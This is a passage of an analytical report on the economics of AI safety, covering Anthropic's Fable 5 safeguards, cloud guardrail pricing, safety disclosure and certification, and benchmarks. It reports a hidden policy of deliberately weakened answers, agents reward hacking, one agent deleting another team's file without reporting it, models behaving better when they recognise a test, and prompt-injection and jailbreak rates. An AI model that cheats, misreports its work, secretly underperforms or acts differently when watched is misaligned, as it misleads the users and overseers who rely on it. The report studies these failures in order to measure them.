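Customers also objected to how often Fable 5's safeguards interrupted legitimate work. When its classifiers flagged a question about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry as too risky, they could pass it to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to Forrester, Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, but a security or medical company would probably encounter it much more often than the average user.

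One restriction caused an outcry because it was hidden. When someone asked for help developing advanced language models, Fable 5 could give a deliberately weakened answer without telling them. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Two days after the launch, Willison (2026) noted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* that Anthropic had apologised and promised to make the restriction visible, though the restriction itself remained.

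Bigger changes arrived with Fable 5.1 at the start of September. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* gives two figures, which measure different things.

The safeguards now fire 85% less often on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine than they did at Fable 5's launch. That figure doesn't cover dangerous questions, so it doesn't show whether the safeguards miss more of those. Requests about life sciences research and development still go to an Opus model.

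Cybersecurity interventions per session fell by around 60% for users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. That figure counts justified interventions as well as mistaken ones. Part of the drop came from a policy change that lets Fable 5.1 look for weaknesses in software, though not write programs to exploit them.

If, for example, interventions fell from 100 to 40, and 25 of the 60 that disappeared had blocked searches for weaknesses, better accuracy would explain only the other 35. Anthropic doesn't give the real split, and elsewhere in the announcement it describes the 60% as a drop in false positives, meaning harmless requests blocked by mistake. That description makes the safeguards sound more accurate but doesn't show how much the rules were loosened. Finding a weakness helps defenders repair it, but it is also the first step in many attacks.

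To check that the new cybersecurity safeguards were hard to defeat, Anthropic commissioned tests from two outside organisations and automated testing by the security company Gray Swan. Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical way around them. These tests cover what the safeguards are still meant to block, so they don't measure any harm from what Anthropic now allows.

### Did buyers weaken the safeguard?

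Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is stronger than the zero data retention that customers had before June, because it can connect suspicious requests over time. It is weaker than the June rule in at least one way, because Anthropic can't read a flagged conversation to find out what happened. If a company's own managers are behind the misuse, the company is now reviewing itself. Anthropic may also struggle to reconstruct an attack that uses several companies' accounts, since it can't compare the conversations.

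Customer objections weakened the safeguard during the transition. In August, Anthropic had called stored data essential for detecting attacks spread over several requests. From September 1, it let eligible customers use the same model without data storage, although the replacement safeguard was not available for another 12 weeks. Checks on individual requests continued throughout. Many of these customers were well-run companies with little interest in attacking anyone, but criminals also steal login details from such companies.

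Buyers contributed months of advice to the better safeguard and now supply storage and reviewers for it. They pay Anthropic no premium, so we can't tell how much they would pay for it. Anthropic funded the system to keep customers and win new ones, so demand influenced the investment through sales volume instead of price.

In return, customers mostly get protection from harm to themselves. The alerts can warn a bank that someone has stolen its login details, or that one of its agents has broken into an internal database. They also protect outsiders if the thief or the agent was about to attack another company. The bank has its own reason to investigate such cases.

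Regulated companies seem to have objected to who held and read the data, not to monitoring itself. Banks already monitor their own employees for misconduct, and they accepted automated analysis and 30 days of storage once the data stayed with them. This account comes mainly from Anthropic and the customers who helped design the system, all of whom had reason to present the compromise as a success. The restrictions at Nvidia and Booz Allen also fit this explanation, since a company worried about its trade secrets cares who holds them.

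Security specialists interviewed by Global Security Mag disagreed about how seriously to take the objection. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security compared it to early worries about cloud computing, which faded as people got used to keeping data on other companies' servers. Donald McFarlane of Xcape argued that a company holding someone else's data should have duties like those of a person looking after someone else's property. Strand may underestimate the legal problem, because a bank must follow confidentiality rules even if its staff are comfortable with a supplier.

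Customers who complained about refusals, by contrast, wanted fewer interventions from safeguards that mainly protect other people, regardless of where the data was stored. More accurate safeguards could satisfy these customers without making others less safe, but Anthropic also relaxed a rule.

### Did the dispute cost Anthropic sales?

Anthropic treated the dispute as a financial risk. It discusses data retention on page 49 of its prospectus, according to thezvi. The published sales figures don't show how much revenue the June rule cost.

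Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in the third quarter. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Updates IPO Filing As Investors Push For Lower Valuation* reports that sales rose 47% from the second quarter to the third, after rising 144% the quarter before. Percentage growth tends to fall as a company gets larger, but the dollar increase also shrank, from about $6.8 billion in the second quarter to $5.4 billion in the third, based on the totals in Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. Eligible customers couldn't use Fable 5 with zero data retention for the first two months of the third quarter, so the timing is consistent with lost sales.

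Other explanations fit just as well. thezvi mentions dislike of several Opus models, strong competition from OpenAI's Astra and a possible seasonal dip. Fable 5 was also expensive. In June, US export restrictions led Anthropic to temporarily switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers (Reuters, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, 2026).

Some customers who rejected the June rule may also have used Claude Opus 5, which was exempt, and their spending on it would still count towards Anthropic's revenue.

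Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that the same group of customers was spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. With growth that fast, a few contracts lost in July and August would barely affect the figure, so it can't show whether Anthropic lost any over the monitoring.

Anthropic could make a better estimate from its own records. In September it cut Fable's running costs and reduced interruptions for everyone, but offered zero data retention only to eligible customers. If their spending on Fable then rose faster than that of similar customers who had never had zero data retention, the difference would suggest how much the June rule had been costing Anthropic. The company hasn't published such a comparison.

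If CNA's source is right, Anthropic began the redesign months before it had third-quarter results. It was also about to sell shares, and Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* interpreted the September changes as a commercially friendly gesture. Fear of losing customers may therefore have been enough to change the policy, whether or not many left.

Anthropic attributed its $567 million operating loss in the third quarter mainly to $5 billion of computing capacity bought on expensive short-term contracts, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*. The loss is therefore not evidence that customers objected to the company's safety monitoring.

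## What do cloud platforms sell as safety, and at what price?

Customers who buy a model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft get whatever safety the developer trained into it, and can also buy the platform's own safety services, mainly filters known as guardrails. Few safety features have a visible price, but Amazon publishes one for each type of guardrail.

### What the platforms offer

On Bedrock, every filter is optional. A guardrail is a set of filters that the customer chooses, and AWS, Amazon's cloud business, applies it when the customer's software refers to it in a request to a model. The price list in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock* included these filters in August 2026:

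| Filter | What it does | Price per 1,000 text units |
|---|---|---|
| Content filters | Block harmful text and attempts to manipulate the model | $0.15 |
| Denied topics | Block subjects the customer has ruled out | $0.15 |
| Sensitive information | Removes personal data | $0.10 |
| Contextual grounding | Compares an answer with a source document | $0.10 |
| Automated Reasoning | Checks text against a written policy | $0.17 per policy |
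| Word filters | Block listed words | Free |

A text unit holds up to 1,000 characters, so checking a 200-character question costs as much as checking a 1,000-character one. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics* (2025) describes a newer version, priced the same as the old one, that handles spelling mistakes better and supports up to 60 languages.

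Microsoft's platform, Foundry, turns on content filters by default. For text models in its catalogue, the filters block hateful, sexual, violent and self-harm content of medium severity or above, though Microsoft can't filter certain types of model. Customers can change the thresholds, but they need Microsoft's approval to turn the filters off for models it sells directly. The settings are easy to misread because Microsoft's guide calls "High" the most restrictive setting, although that setting flags only the most severe content.

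Any customer can turn off Microsoft's prompt shields, which screen for manipulated inputs, and its checks for copyrighted text and code. For certain uses, customers must leave some of these on to keep Microsoft's copyright commitment, which protects them by contract against copyright claims. A bank has its own reasons to leave prompt shields on, since they stop strangers from hijacking its assistant. But prompt shields also screen for users trying to get a model to break its safety rules, and a customer who wants to do that can turn them off.

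Microsoft also monitors its customers for abuse, which can involve storing their prompts and having people read them. It may suspend a customer who fails to deal with a problem. Customers with highly confidential data can apply to change the monitoring, but Microsoft may set stricter conditions for some advanced models. Filters are easier to sell to a bank than monitoring, because Microsoft doesn't store prompts or answers in order to filter them.

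### A month of filtered conversations

AWS gives the example of a company whose customer support chatbot handles 1,000 questions an hour. The average question has 200 characters, or one text unit, and the average answer has 1,500 characters, or two text units. The company buys content filters and denied topics, which together cost $0.30 per 1,000 text units, so it pays $0.90 an hour.

Suppose a bank runs this chatbot around the clock for 30 days. It handles 720,000 questions and pays $648 for the filters. To work out the model charge, suppose that a token is about four characters, so each answer is 375 tokens. Each request to the model has 1,000 tokens, because the bank's software adds instructions and account information to the question. The month's traffic is then 720 million input tokens and 270 million output tokens. At Bedrock's list prices, including the standard price for Claude Sonnet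 5 that took effect in September, the bank would pay:

| Model | Model charge | Filter charge | Filters add |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $12,870 | $648 | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $6,210 | $648 | 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $515 | $648 | 126% |

The filters cost the same whichever model the bank uses. They are a small extra on an expensive model but cost more than Luna itself, so a company that switches to a cheap model to save money may be tempted to drop the filters too.

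The bank could also filter the instructions and account information, since an attacker may have hidden a command in a document. Each request would then contain four text units instead of one, and the filter charge would double to $1,296, or 21% of the charge for Sonnet.

### Why the price isn't willingness to pay

When a bank buys the filters for $648 a month, we learn only that they are worth at least that much to it, so the price can reveal little about demand. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%* (2024) announced that in December 2024 the price of content filters fell by 80% and that of denied topics by 85%. At the old prices, the bank's filters would have cost $3,780 a month. A bank willing to pay $2,000 would have refused them in November and bought them in January, even though it valued them the same.

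A customer who refuses may also have a cheaper alternative. Bedrock sells GPT OSS Safeguard 20B, an OpenAI model that sorts text by rules the customer writes, for $0.07 per million input tokens and $0.20 per million output tokens. If checking one conversation took 1,500 input tokens and 200 output tokens, the month's traffic would cost about $104. The bank would need staff to set up and test the model, but it might still save money this way, even if it valued filtering at thousands of dollars.

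Prices also differ by location. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock pricing* lists the older version of the content filter at about €0.26 per 1,000 text units in its European cloud. That is at least 72% more than the price in the table, assuming a euro is worth at least a dollar. The difference may reflect higher running costs, or the lack of alternatives for customers who need European hosting.

When filters are on by default, their use is even weaker evidence of how much buyers value them. A bank that keeps Microsoft's default filters may value them highly, or may never have checked the settings. List prices also leave out the discounts that large customers negotiate and the value lost when filters block harmless questions.

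### When a filter replaces training

Microsoft's training exercise *Apply content filters to prevent the output of harmful content* has students test both the content filter and the protection from the model's own training. They ask a model to help plan a getaway from a bank robbery, which the filter may block. They then ask for an offensive joke about Scotsmen, which the filter may let through but the model may decline to write because of its training.

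Using a filter with a better-trained model is safer than using either alone, but each makes the other less valuable if they prevent the same harm. Suppose a poorly trained model gives the bank's customers 100 bad answers a month, each costing the bank $20. A filter that catches 80% of them saves the bank $1,600, so it is worth buying at $648. If a better-trained model gives only 10 bad answers, the same filter saves $160 and is not worth buying.

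The price of filters also affects what the bank would pay the developer. If filters still cost $3,780, the bank wouldn't buy them for either model. The better model would reduce its losses from $2,000 to $200, so the bank would pay up to $1,800 a month extra for it. At $648, the bank can buy filters for the poor model, which brings its total cost down to $1,048. The better model would then save it only $848, so the bank would pay less than half as much for the developer's training.

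Training affects everyone who uses the model, including customers who don't buy filters, so a developer that trains less because its biggest customers have filters leaves other users with less protection. If only the bank and its customers were at risk, this might be a good outcome, because the cheapest protection would be used. The platform's filters can also work with models hosted elsewhere, such as Google's Gemini, which makes it easier for a buyer to treat safety as separate from the choice of model.

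Some filters complement training. A bank may want its assistant to refuse all questions about investments, but a developer couldn't build that refusal into a model that investment firms also use. The platform's filter can also increase the developer's sales if the bank's risk committee would otherwise forbid the project.

### What filters can't reach

Optional filters protect a buyer from its own users and from outsiders who manipulate its assistant. They don't stop a buyer who intends to harm others, because someone planning to attack a hospital, for example, has no reason to pay 15 cents for a filter that would block them. Only safeguards that a customer can't switch off protect people from such a buyer. These include the model's own training, the developer's classifiers and the platform's abuse monitoring.

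Even mandatory filters have gaps. Microsoft's list of risks has no category specifically for cyberattacks or biology, although the violence filter may catch some requests about weapons. Filters that check each request separately also miss attacks spread over several requests.

Agents are also harder to check because much of what they do never appears in the conversation. Microsoft can scan the instructions an agent sends to other software and the data that comes back, but these checks were still in preview in June 2026 and work only for agents built with Microsoft's agent service. An agent's guardrail completely replaces the guardrail on its underlying model. If a bank sets strict violence filters on a model and then builds an agent whose guardrail checks only the conversation, nothing scans the data it exchanges with other software for violence.

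A content filter wouldn't stop an agent from paying the wrong person, because the payment contains no offensive words. Microsoft offers a preview control called Task Adherence for agents that stray from their instructions, but spending limits and human approval are probably more dependable.

### Can a platform insist on safer models?

In principle, a platform could require test results or particular safeguards before it lists a model, and developers would find that hard to ignore. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue now comes through the cloud platforms, up from 11% in 2023, Hindustan Times reports, citing the prospectus. Anthropic warned investors that these companies can see its prices and commercial terms, and might favour their own models in pricing, placement, integration or access to computing power, according to NDTV Profit.

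Anthropic has also committed to spend at least $114.5 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft, whether or not it uses the capacity. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time. A developer in this position can't easily refuse a platform's conditions, whether they call for more safety or less.

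But platforms have reasons not to be strict. They earn a fee on every sale. At the rate Reuters calculated for 2025, the fee on the bank's $6,210 of Claude use would be about $990. Amazon would also receive the $648 for filters, about two-thirds as much as the fee, before the cost of running them. A very unsafe model could drive customers away, but the platform benefits if a model is safe enough to sell and customers still buy filters for it.

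A strict safety condition could, however, look like an excuse to push out a rival, because Amazon also sells its own models. If the bank moved $100 of work from Claude to one of them, Amazon would lose a fee of about $16 and at most another $8 through its stake of roughly 9% in Anthropic. It would collect the whole $100, so it would gain from the switch as long as running its own model cost less than about $76. (This ignores the computing power Anthropic buys from Amazon, which Anthropic must pay for regardless.) Anthropic told investors that its ties to the cloud providers had already attracted antitrust scrutiny.

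Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and Google about $23 billion, but these investments give them less formal power over safety than their size suggests. According to Anthropic's prospectus, its non-voting shares belong mainly to strategic business partners, and thezvi lists Google and Amazon among the holders. The platforms' influence comes mostly from what they sell and buy.

Platforms seem to have used their position more to add filters than to exclude models. Microsoft puts its guardrails on every model it sells directly, apart from audio models. Bedrock's price list covers 19 developers, including several Chinese companies with open-weight models. Refusing to list those models would achieve little, because anyone could download them. A platform can also steer buyers more gently, for example by ranking models for safety.

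The clearest safety restriction on Bedrock's price list is that customers have to ask Anthropic for access to Claude Mythos 5. Developers can evidently control who gets their most dangerous models, even when a platform handles the sale.

### One model, different checks

The same model can come with different safeguards depending on where a customer buys it. Under the June 2026 data retention rule, Claude conversations stored through Amazon's Bedrock stay in the customer's AWS environment, but Anthropic handles those stored through a second service, Claude Platform on AWS. On Microsoft's platform, a customer with zero data retention has to create a separate subscription to use the models the rule covers.

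Identity checks also vary by type of customer. From July 2026, Anthropic could ask people on its consumer plans for government identification and a photo or video of themselves, according to Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use*. The policy doesn't apply to business subscribers or to customers whose software connects directly to the model. Those customers may face other checks, but the prospectus warns that such differences could limit Anthropic's ability to keep out malicious users.

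Differences like these matter more than an average would suggest. Suppose one channel catches 90% of false identities and another catches 50%. If attackers chose between them at random, Anthropic would stop 70% of them. But attackers who know the difference will all use the second channel, and half of them will get through. Stricter checks in the first channel wouldn't help, and the second channel's platform would have to pay for better checks that mostly benefit strangers.

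## How can buyers tell which models are safer?

A bank choosing a model can see its price, but not how often it will cheat on a task or follow a command hidden in an email. Akerlof's argument about used cars implies that safe models may disappear from such a market, but their developers could show buyers evidence of safety. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each concluded that when sellers can show such evidence, almost all of them will, and that buyers should treat silence as bad news.

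### Why silence should be bad news

Suppose five developers sell models that are worth 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 to a buyer, depending on how safe they are. Each developer knows what its model is worth and can prove it for free. If nobody discloses, the buyer pays the average, 80, so the developers of the two best models gain by disclosing. The buyer then knows that a silent developer's model is worth 60, 70 or 80 and pays only 70, which gives the developer of the 80 model a reason to disclose. The buyer now pays a silent developer only 65, so the developer of the 70 model discloses too. The buyer can then infer that the one remaining silent developer has the worst model. Economists call this *unraveling*.

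A modest cost of proof can stop the process. If proof costs 12, the developers of the two best models still disclose, and silent developers get 70. The developer of the 80 model would have 68 left after paying for proof, so it stays silent. The buyer can't tell the three remaining models apart, so a silent developer may have the worst model or a middling one.

Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, reviewed studies of healthcare, education and finance and concluded that unraveling often doesn't happen in practice. It depends on several conditions, and AI meets most of them poorly:

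- Sellers must know how safe their products are, and developers sometimes don't.
- Buyers must be able to trust what sellers disclose, at little cost to either side. A developer can publish a score cheaply, but a buyer who wants to check it may need hundreds of test runs.
- The product must stay the same. Developers release new models every few months and adjust their safeguards in between.
- Buyers must agree on which product is better. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, two Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of questions they were unsure about, while two OpenAI models answered more often and made more things up, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*. A law firm and a marketing agency might reasonably disagree about which is safer.
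- Buyers must notice when a seller is silent, and understand the evidence when it isn't.

The last condition is hard to meet. *Your enterprise customers don't know how to buy AI* (Yen, 2026) reports a survey of 123 senior managers, a third of whom said their main obstacle was a lack of capacity to research and test new tools. About 70% didn't measure AI's impact. The survey wasn't about safety, and Yen invests in companies that sell to such buyers. But a company that doesn't measure AI's impact probably doesn't measure how often AI fails either.

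Ruling out rare failures also takes a lot of testing. If an agent cheats on 1% of tasks, there is a 5% chance that it will complete 300 tasks without cheating. A bank therefore needs about 300 clean runs before it can be reasonably confident that the rate is below 1%. If an employee takes 20 minutes to check each run, that is 100 hours of work for one model, and the bank has to start again when the developer replaces the model. To be equally confident that a failure happens less than once in a million runs, the bank would need about three million clean runs.

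It would be cheaper for one organisation to test each model and publish the results, but each bank could then read them without paying, so banks would face the same collective-action problem as the travel agencies.

### What a buyer can find out

| Source | What it examines | Who does the work | Who pays | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System card | One model, on the developer's own tests | The developer | The developer | How the model behaves in the buyer's product |
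| Questionnaire | A supplier's policies and controls | The supplier answers and the buyer reads | Both, in staff time | Whether the answers are true |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | How an organisation manages AI | An outside certification body | The organisation | Whether a particular model is safe |
| SOC 2 report | Controls over systems and customer data | An accounting firm | The supplier | How often a model cheats or obeys an attacker |
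| Independent test | A model's behaviour on set tasks | A company, non-profit or government body | Varies | The effect of the buyer's own controls |
| Cloud safety ranking | Models' scores on standard tests | The cloud platform | The platform | Risks the tests don't cover |
| Embedded assessor | A developer's internal work | Outsiders with access to the developer | Donors or the developer | How the model will perform for a given buyer |

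A *system card*, the report a developer publishes about a new model, often contains more detail about safety than any other document a buyer can get. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra describes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This helps a customer decide whether to upgrade, but not whether to choose Astra over a competitor's model. OpenAI also acknowledges that a model's awareness of being tested limits what such results can show. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test may behave worse in actual use.

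Questionnaires let a buyer ask about its own concerns, such as where a supplier stores customer records. But suppliers assess themselves, and a software vendor may know little about how the developer trained the underlying model.

The two certificates cover a company's processes and controls, though they are easy to mistake for safety ratings. Either may reassure a bank about its records, but neither measures whether an agent will obey a command hidden in a document. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI. An auditor checks, for example, whether a company has assigned responsibility for AI risks and has a process for assessing them. A company could pass with a model that is easy to manipulate, provided it had identified the problem and followed its process for dealing with it. SOC 2 comes from the American accounting profession. It always covers security, and the supplier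 can choose to add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report assesses the design of the controls on a single date, while a Type 2 report also tests whether they worked over a period of months.

Cloud rankings save buyers the most time because they appear where customers choose a model. Microsoft's Foundry catalogue, for example, ranks models for safety on public tests such as HarmBench, which measures how often a model can be made to help with harmful requests. Developers can see these tests too, so a model may score well partly because its training data included similar questions. The platform also earns fees on the models it ranks.

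Assessors embedded in an AI company see the most, but they are the hardest for buyers to use. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) asks whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight.

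Evaluators' funding is one reason to doubt their independence. Transluce, another non-profit evaluator, received 32% of its 2025 revenue from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*. All of it was donated without conditions, and Transluce says it has never done a paid evaluation. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that the same donors and staff move among many of these organisations and the companies they assess. Evaluators share a standard for independence, AEF-1, but Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) finds gaps in it. For example, its employment check misses recent jobs at the developer and pending job offers. An evaluator may also soften a report so that the developer invites it back. These are reasons an assessor might be lenient, not evidence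 that a particular report was wrong. Disclosure at least lets buyers judge the risk, and few buyers know as much about who funds their certification body.

### Gray Swan's test of cheating

On December 1, 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched a public record of how models perform on 17 safety tests. One measures *reward hacking*, in which an agent finds a way to appear successful without doing the job properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

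The test has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated workplaces, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios. The table combines results from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* by Faisal and iAfrica.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
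|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Gray Swan tested 20 models, including four open-weight models that cheated in 16.6% to 44.1% of runs. It keeps the test questions private so developers can't train on them.

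Gray Swan (2026) says it pays for its public tests itself and controls what it publishes. It also sells private tests to developers, and it built 12 of the 17 public tests with Nvidia, whose models appear in the results. The partnership doesn't seem to have helped Nvidia's results much. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL came last in a separate test of prompt injection, in which attackers took control of it within 15 attempts 94.3% of the time.

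### What a bank could infer

The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be due to chance, but smaller gaps are less reliable. Faisal reports that the margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its true rate could be close to that of GPT-6.2 Sol or Gemini 4 Neon. Buyers also can't rely on the developer's name, since Google has models at both 8.0% and 62.8%. So a bank needs the result for the exact version it plans to use.

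Another test, CheatBench, which the non-profit Center for AI Safety published in October, gives quite different numbers. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* gives Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 11%, the best in that ranking, followed by Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 at 39%. Gemini and DeepSeek scored 75%, and Grok 78%. Both tests put Claude well ahead of Grok. But OpenAI's models took the top four places in Gray Swan's test, whereas any OpenAI model on CheatBench must have come third or lower. A bank could use either test to rule out the worst models, but would be unwise to choose between Claude and GPT based on only one test.

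To put a money value on a score, the bank also has to estimate how often its agents will have a chance to cheat. If they do 10,000 tasks a month and 5% of those tasks offer a shortcut like the ones in Gray Swan's scenarios, they will have 500 chances a month. GPT-6.2 Astra would cheat about 4 times and Gemini 3.8 Flash 314 times. If each cheat costs the bank £50, it should be willing to pay up to £15,500 a month more for Astra than for Gemini. Astra is worth only about £825 a month more than Claude Opus 5.5, which would cheat about 20 times. Given the margin of error for Opus alone, that figure could be anywhere from £100 to £1,750.

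The 5% is a guess, and real data on it is scarce. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. Such counts can miss cases. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, treats its own figures for cheating as lower bounds because the automated monitor may overlook some instances. NIST, the American standards agency, gives a similar warning about its own counts.

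A score also doesn't reflect what the bank can do to reduce cheating. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that simple instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes keep cheating under control. If an instruction like that prevented 90% of the cheats by either model, Astra's advantage over Gemini 3.8 Flash would shrink from £15,500 to £1,550. However, the bank's tasks may be longer than the ones in the test. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on both separate tasks and chains of linked tasks, with longer chains representing longer jobs. A bank that plans to leave an agent working overnight would learn more from results on the long chains.

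No single ranking covers every risk. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best on prompt injection, with attackers succeeding within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time. A bank whose agents read strangers' emails might therefore choose a Google model, while one whose agents write software from internal instructions might choose an OpenAI model.

Cheating and prompt injection both threaten the bank directly. Gray Swan also measures how often people can get a model to help with chemical or biological weapons. GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards failed in 1.4% of single attempts for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological ones, compared with 5.7% and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon. These results may matter more to the public than anything else on the tracker, but the bank has almost no financial reason to act on them.

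### When a seal attracts the wrong sellers

Busy buyers may prefer a seal of approval to a page of test results, and some websites showed shoppers such seals in the 2000s. TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, certified sites that met its privacy rules. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared certified sites with others in a sample of more than 500,000, using data from SiteAdvisor, a company that automatically checked sites for spam, spyware and scams. (Edelman was on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.) *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, also by Edelman, reports that 5.4% of the TRUSTe-certified sites were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others.

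A seal is good news only if safe sellers are more likely to have it than unsafe ones. In Edelman's notation,

$$P(s \mid t) > P(s \mid \bar{t})$$

where $s$ means that a site has the seal, $t$ that it is trustworthy and $\bar{t}$ that it isn't. If getting the seal takes little effort, the condition can fail, because a famous company hardly needs a seal while a dubious one needs all the reassurance it can buy.

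Suppose 80 of 100 AI vendors are safe and 20 are unsafe. A quarter of the safe vendors apply for a safety seal, as do half of the unsafe ones. If the certifier approves every applicant, 10 of the 30 certified vendors are unsafe, or 33%, compared with 14% of the 70 vendors without a seal. A buyer who insisted on the seal would be more than twice as likely to choose an unsafe vendor as a buyer who chose one without it.

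TRUSTe had little reason to be strict, because its income came from the sites it certified. Edelman cites a report that TRUSTe revoked only two certifications in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a site to change anything.

TRUSTe (2006) replied that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. This shows that TRUSTe did some checking, but not that it checked enough. In the example, suppose the certifier rejects 4 of the 30 applicants, about the same proportion, and all four are unsafe. Then 23% of certified vendors are still unsafe, compared with 19% of the others.

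Stricter checks can reverse the result. If an audit catches 8 of the 10 unsafe applicants and approves all the safe ones, only 9% of certified vendors are unsafe, compared with 23% of the rest. In this example, certified vendors are safer than the rest once the audit catches more than half of the unsafe applicants. Edelman found some support for this in practice, because the seal from BBBOnline, a competing scheme with somewhat stricter rules, had limited positive value.

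A certification scheme can work even if sellers pay for it. Stahl and Strausz (2017) argue that a market can be more transparent when sellers pay than when buyers do, because buyers can learn from a seller's decision not to get certified. That works only if the certifier is honest and buyers notice the missing certificate. Underwriters Laboratories began in 1894 as a bureau that tested electrical equipment for a fee, and Dranove and Jin say it gave makers of good equipment a way to stand out. It tested the products themselves, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 auditors don't test AI models. AIUC-1, a newer standard for AI agents, does include technical tests.

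### Do ratings change what companies buy?

Gray Swan's tracker is only days old, so it can't yet have had a visible effect on sales. Older markets offer some evidence that ratings matter. Dranove and Jin report the conventional wisdom that good reviews in *Consumer Reports* were critical to Japanese carmakers' success in America in the 1970s. Many American insurers refuse to pay for treatment at hospitals without a recognised credential, which gives hospitals a strong reason to get one even if patients haven't heard of it. Edelman cites a study of shopping sites in which merchants with seals could charge more without losing customers. This last finding is a little worrying given what happened at TRUSTe, because it suggests buyers may pay for a seal without knowing whether it means anything.

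Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, make the fullest case that information could reward safer AI companies. They argue that uncertainty about risk keeps many companies from adopting AI, and that standard disclosures would let insurers, auditors, investors and purchasing departments compare suppliers. Safer companies would then attract more capital, get better terms and win more contracts, and their competitors would copy them. They express the value of an AI investment as

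$$\text{RAV} = E(X) - \lambda\,\sigma(X)$$

where RAV is the risk-adjusted value, $E(X)$ is the expected return, $\sigma(X)$ measures how much the return could vary and $\lambda$ is how strongly the buyer dislikes that variation.

Suppose two agents each have an expected return, $E(X)$, of 100, but one's return varies by 20 and the other's by 50. If a buyer subtracts half of that variation ($\lambda = 0.5$), the steadier agent is worth 90 and the other 75. A buyer who knew this would pay 15 more for the steadier agent, but one who couldn't tell them apart would pay no premium for either. Disclosing the variation would therefore give developers a reason to make their agents more reliable. Tomei and colleagues acknowledge that $E(X)$ doesn't include harm to others unless somebody deliberately adds it.

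They also suggest that poor information can change $\lambda$ itself, making some buyers too cautious and others, especially during hype, too bold. If hype lowered $\lambda$ to 0.3, the buyer would pay only 9 extra for the steadier agent. Better information would then increase demand for safety, but it could reduce demand from a buyer whom uncertainty had made too cautious.

Tomei and colleagues' evidence for these effects comes from outside AI. For instance, after criticism of its security during the pandemic, the video-call company Zoom hired outside firms to audit its systems and then introduced stronger encryption. This shows that a supplier under pressure may pay for an audit and act on it, but not that customers chose Zoom because of the results. Zoom's customers were also worried about their own calls, so we can learn little from the case about whether an audit would lead companies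 to pay for safety that protects other people. Tomei and colleagues don't claim that markets alone can protect society.

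## What do AI contracts promise about safety?

A bank that can't judge a model's safety could ask the developer to promise that the model is safe, and to pay if it isn't. The bank would also learn something from the developer's response, because a developer that knew its model was unreliable would hesitate to sign. The standard contracts for the leading models contain very few such promises.

A *warranty* is a promise about a product's quality. An *indemnity* is a promise to cover the other party's losses from stated claims, such as a copyright lawsuit. A *liability cap* limits what one party can recover from the other.

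### The standard terms

Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* as of November 2026, customers get Claude "as is". Anthropic doesn't warrant that Claude's answers are accurate or complete. Customers have to decide whether an answer suits their purpose and whether a person should review it before it is used. If a bank's Claude-based assistant invents a fee, Anthropic has probably not broken any promise.

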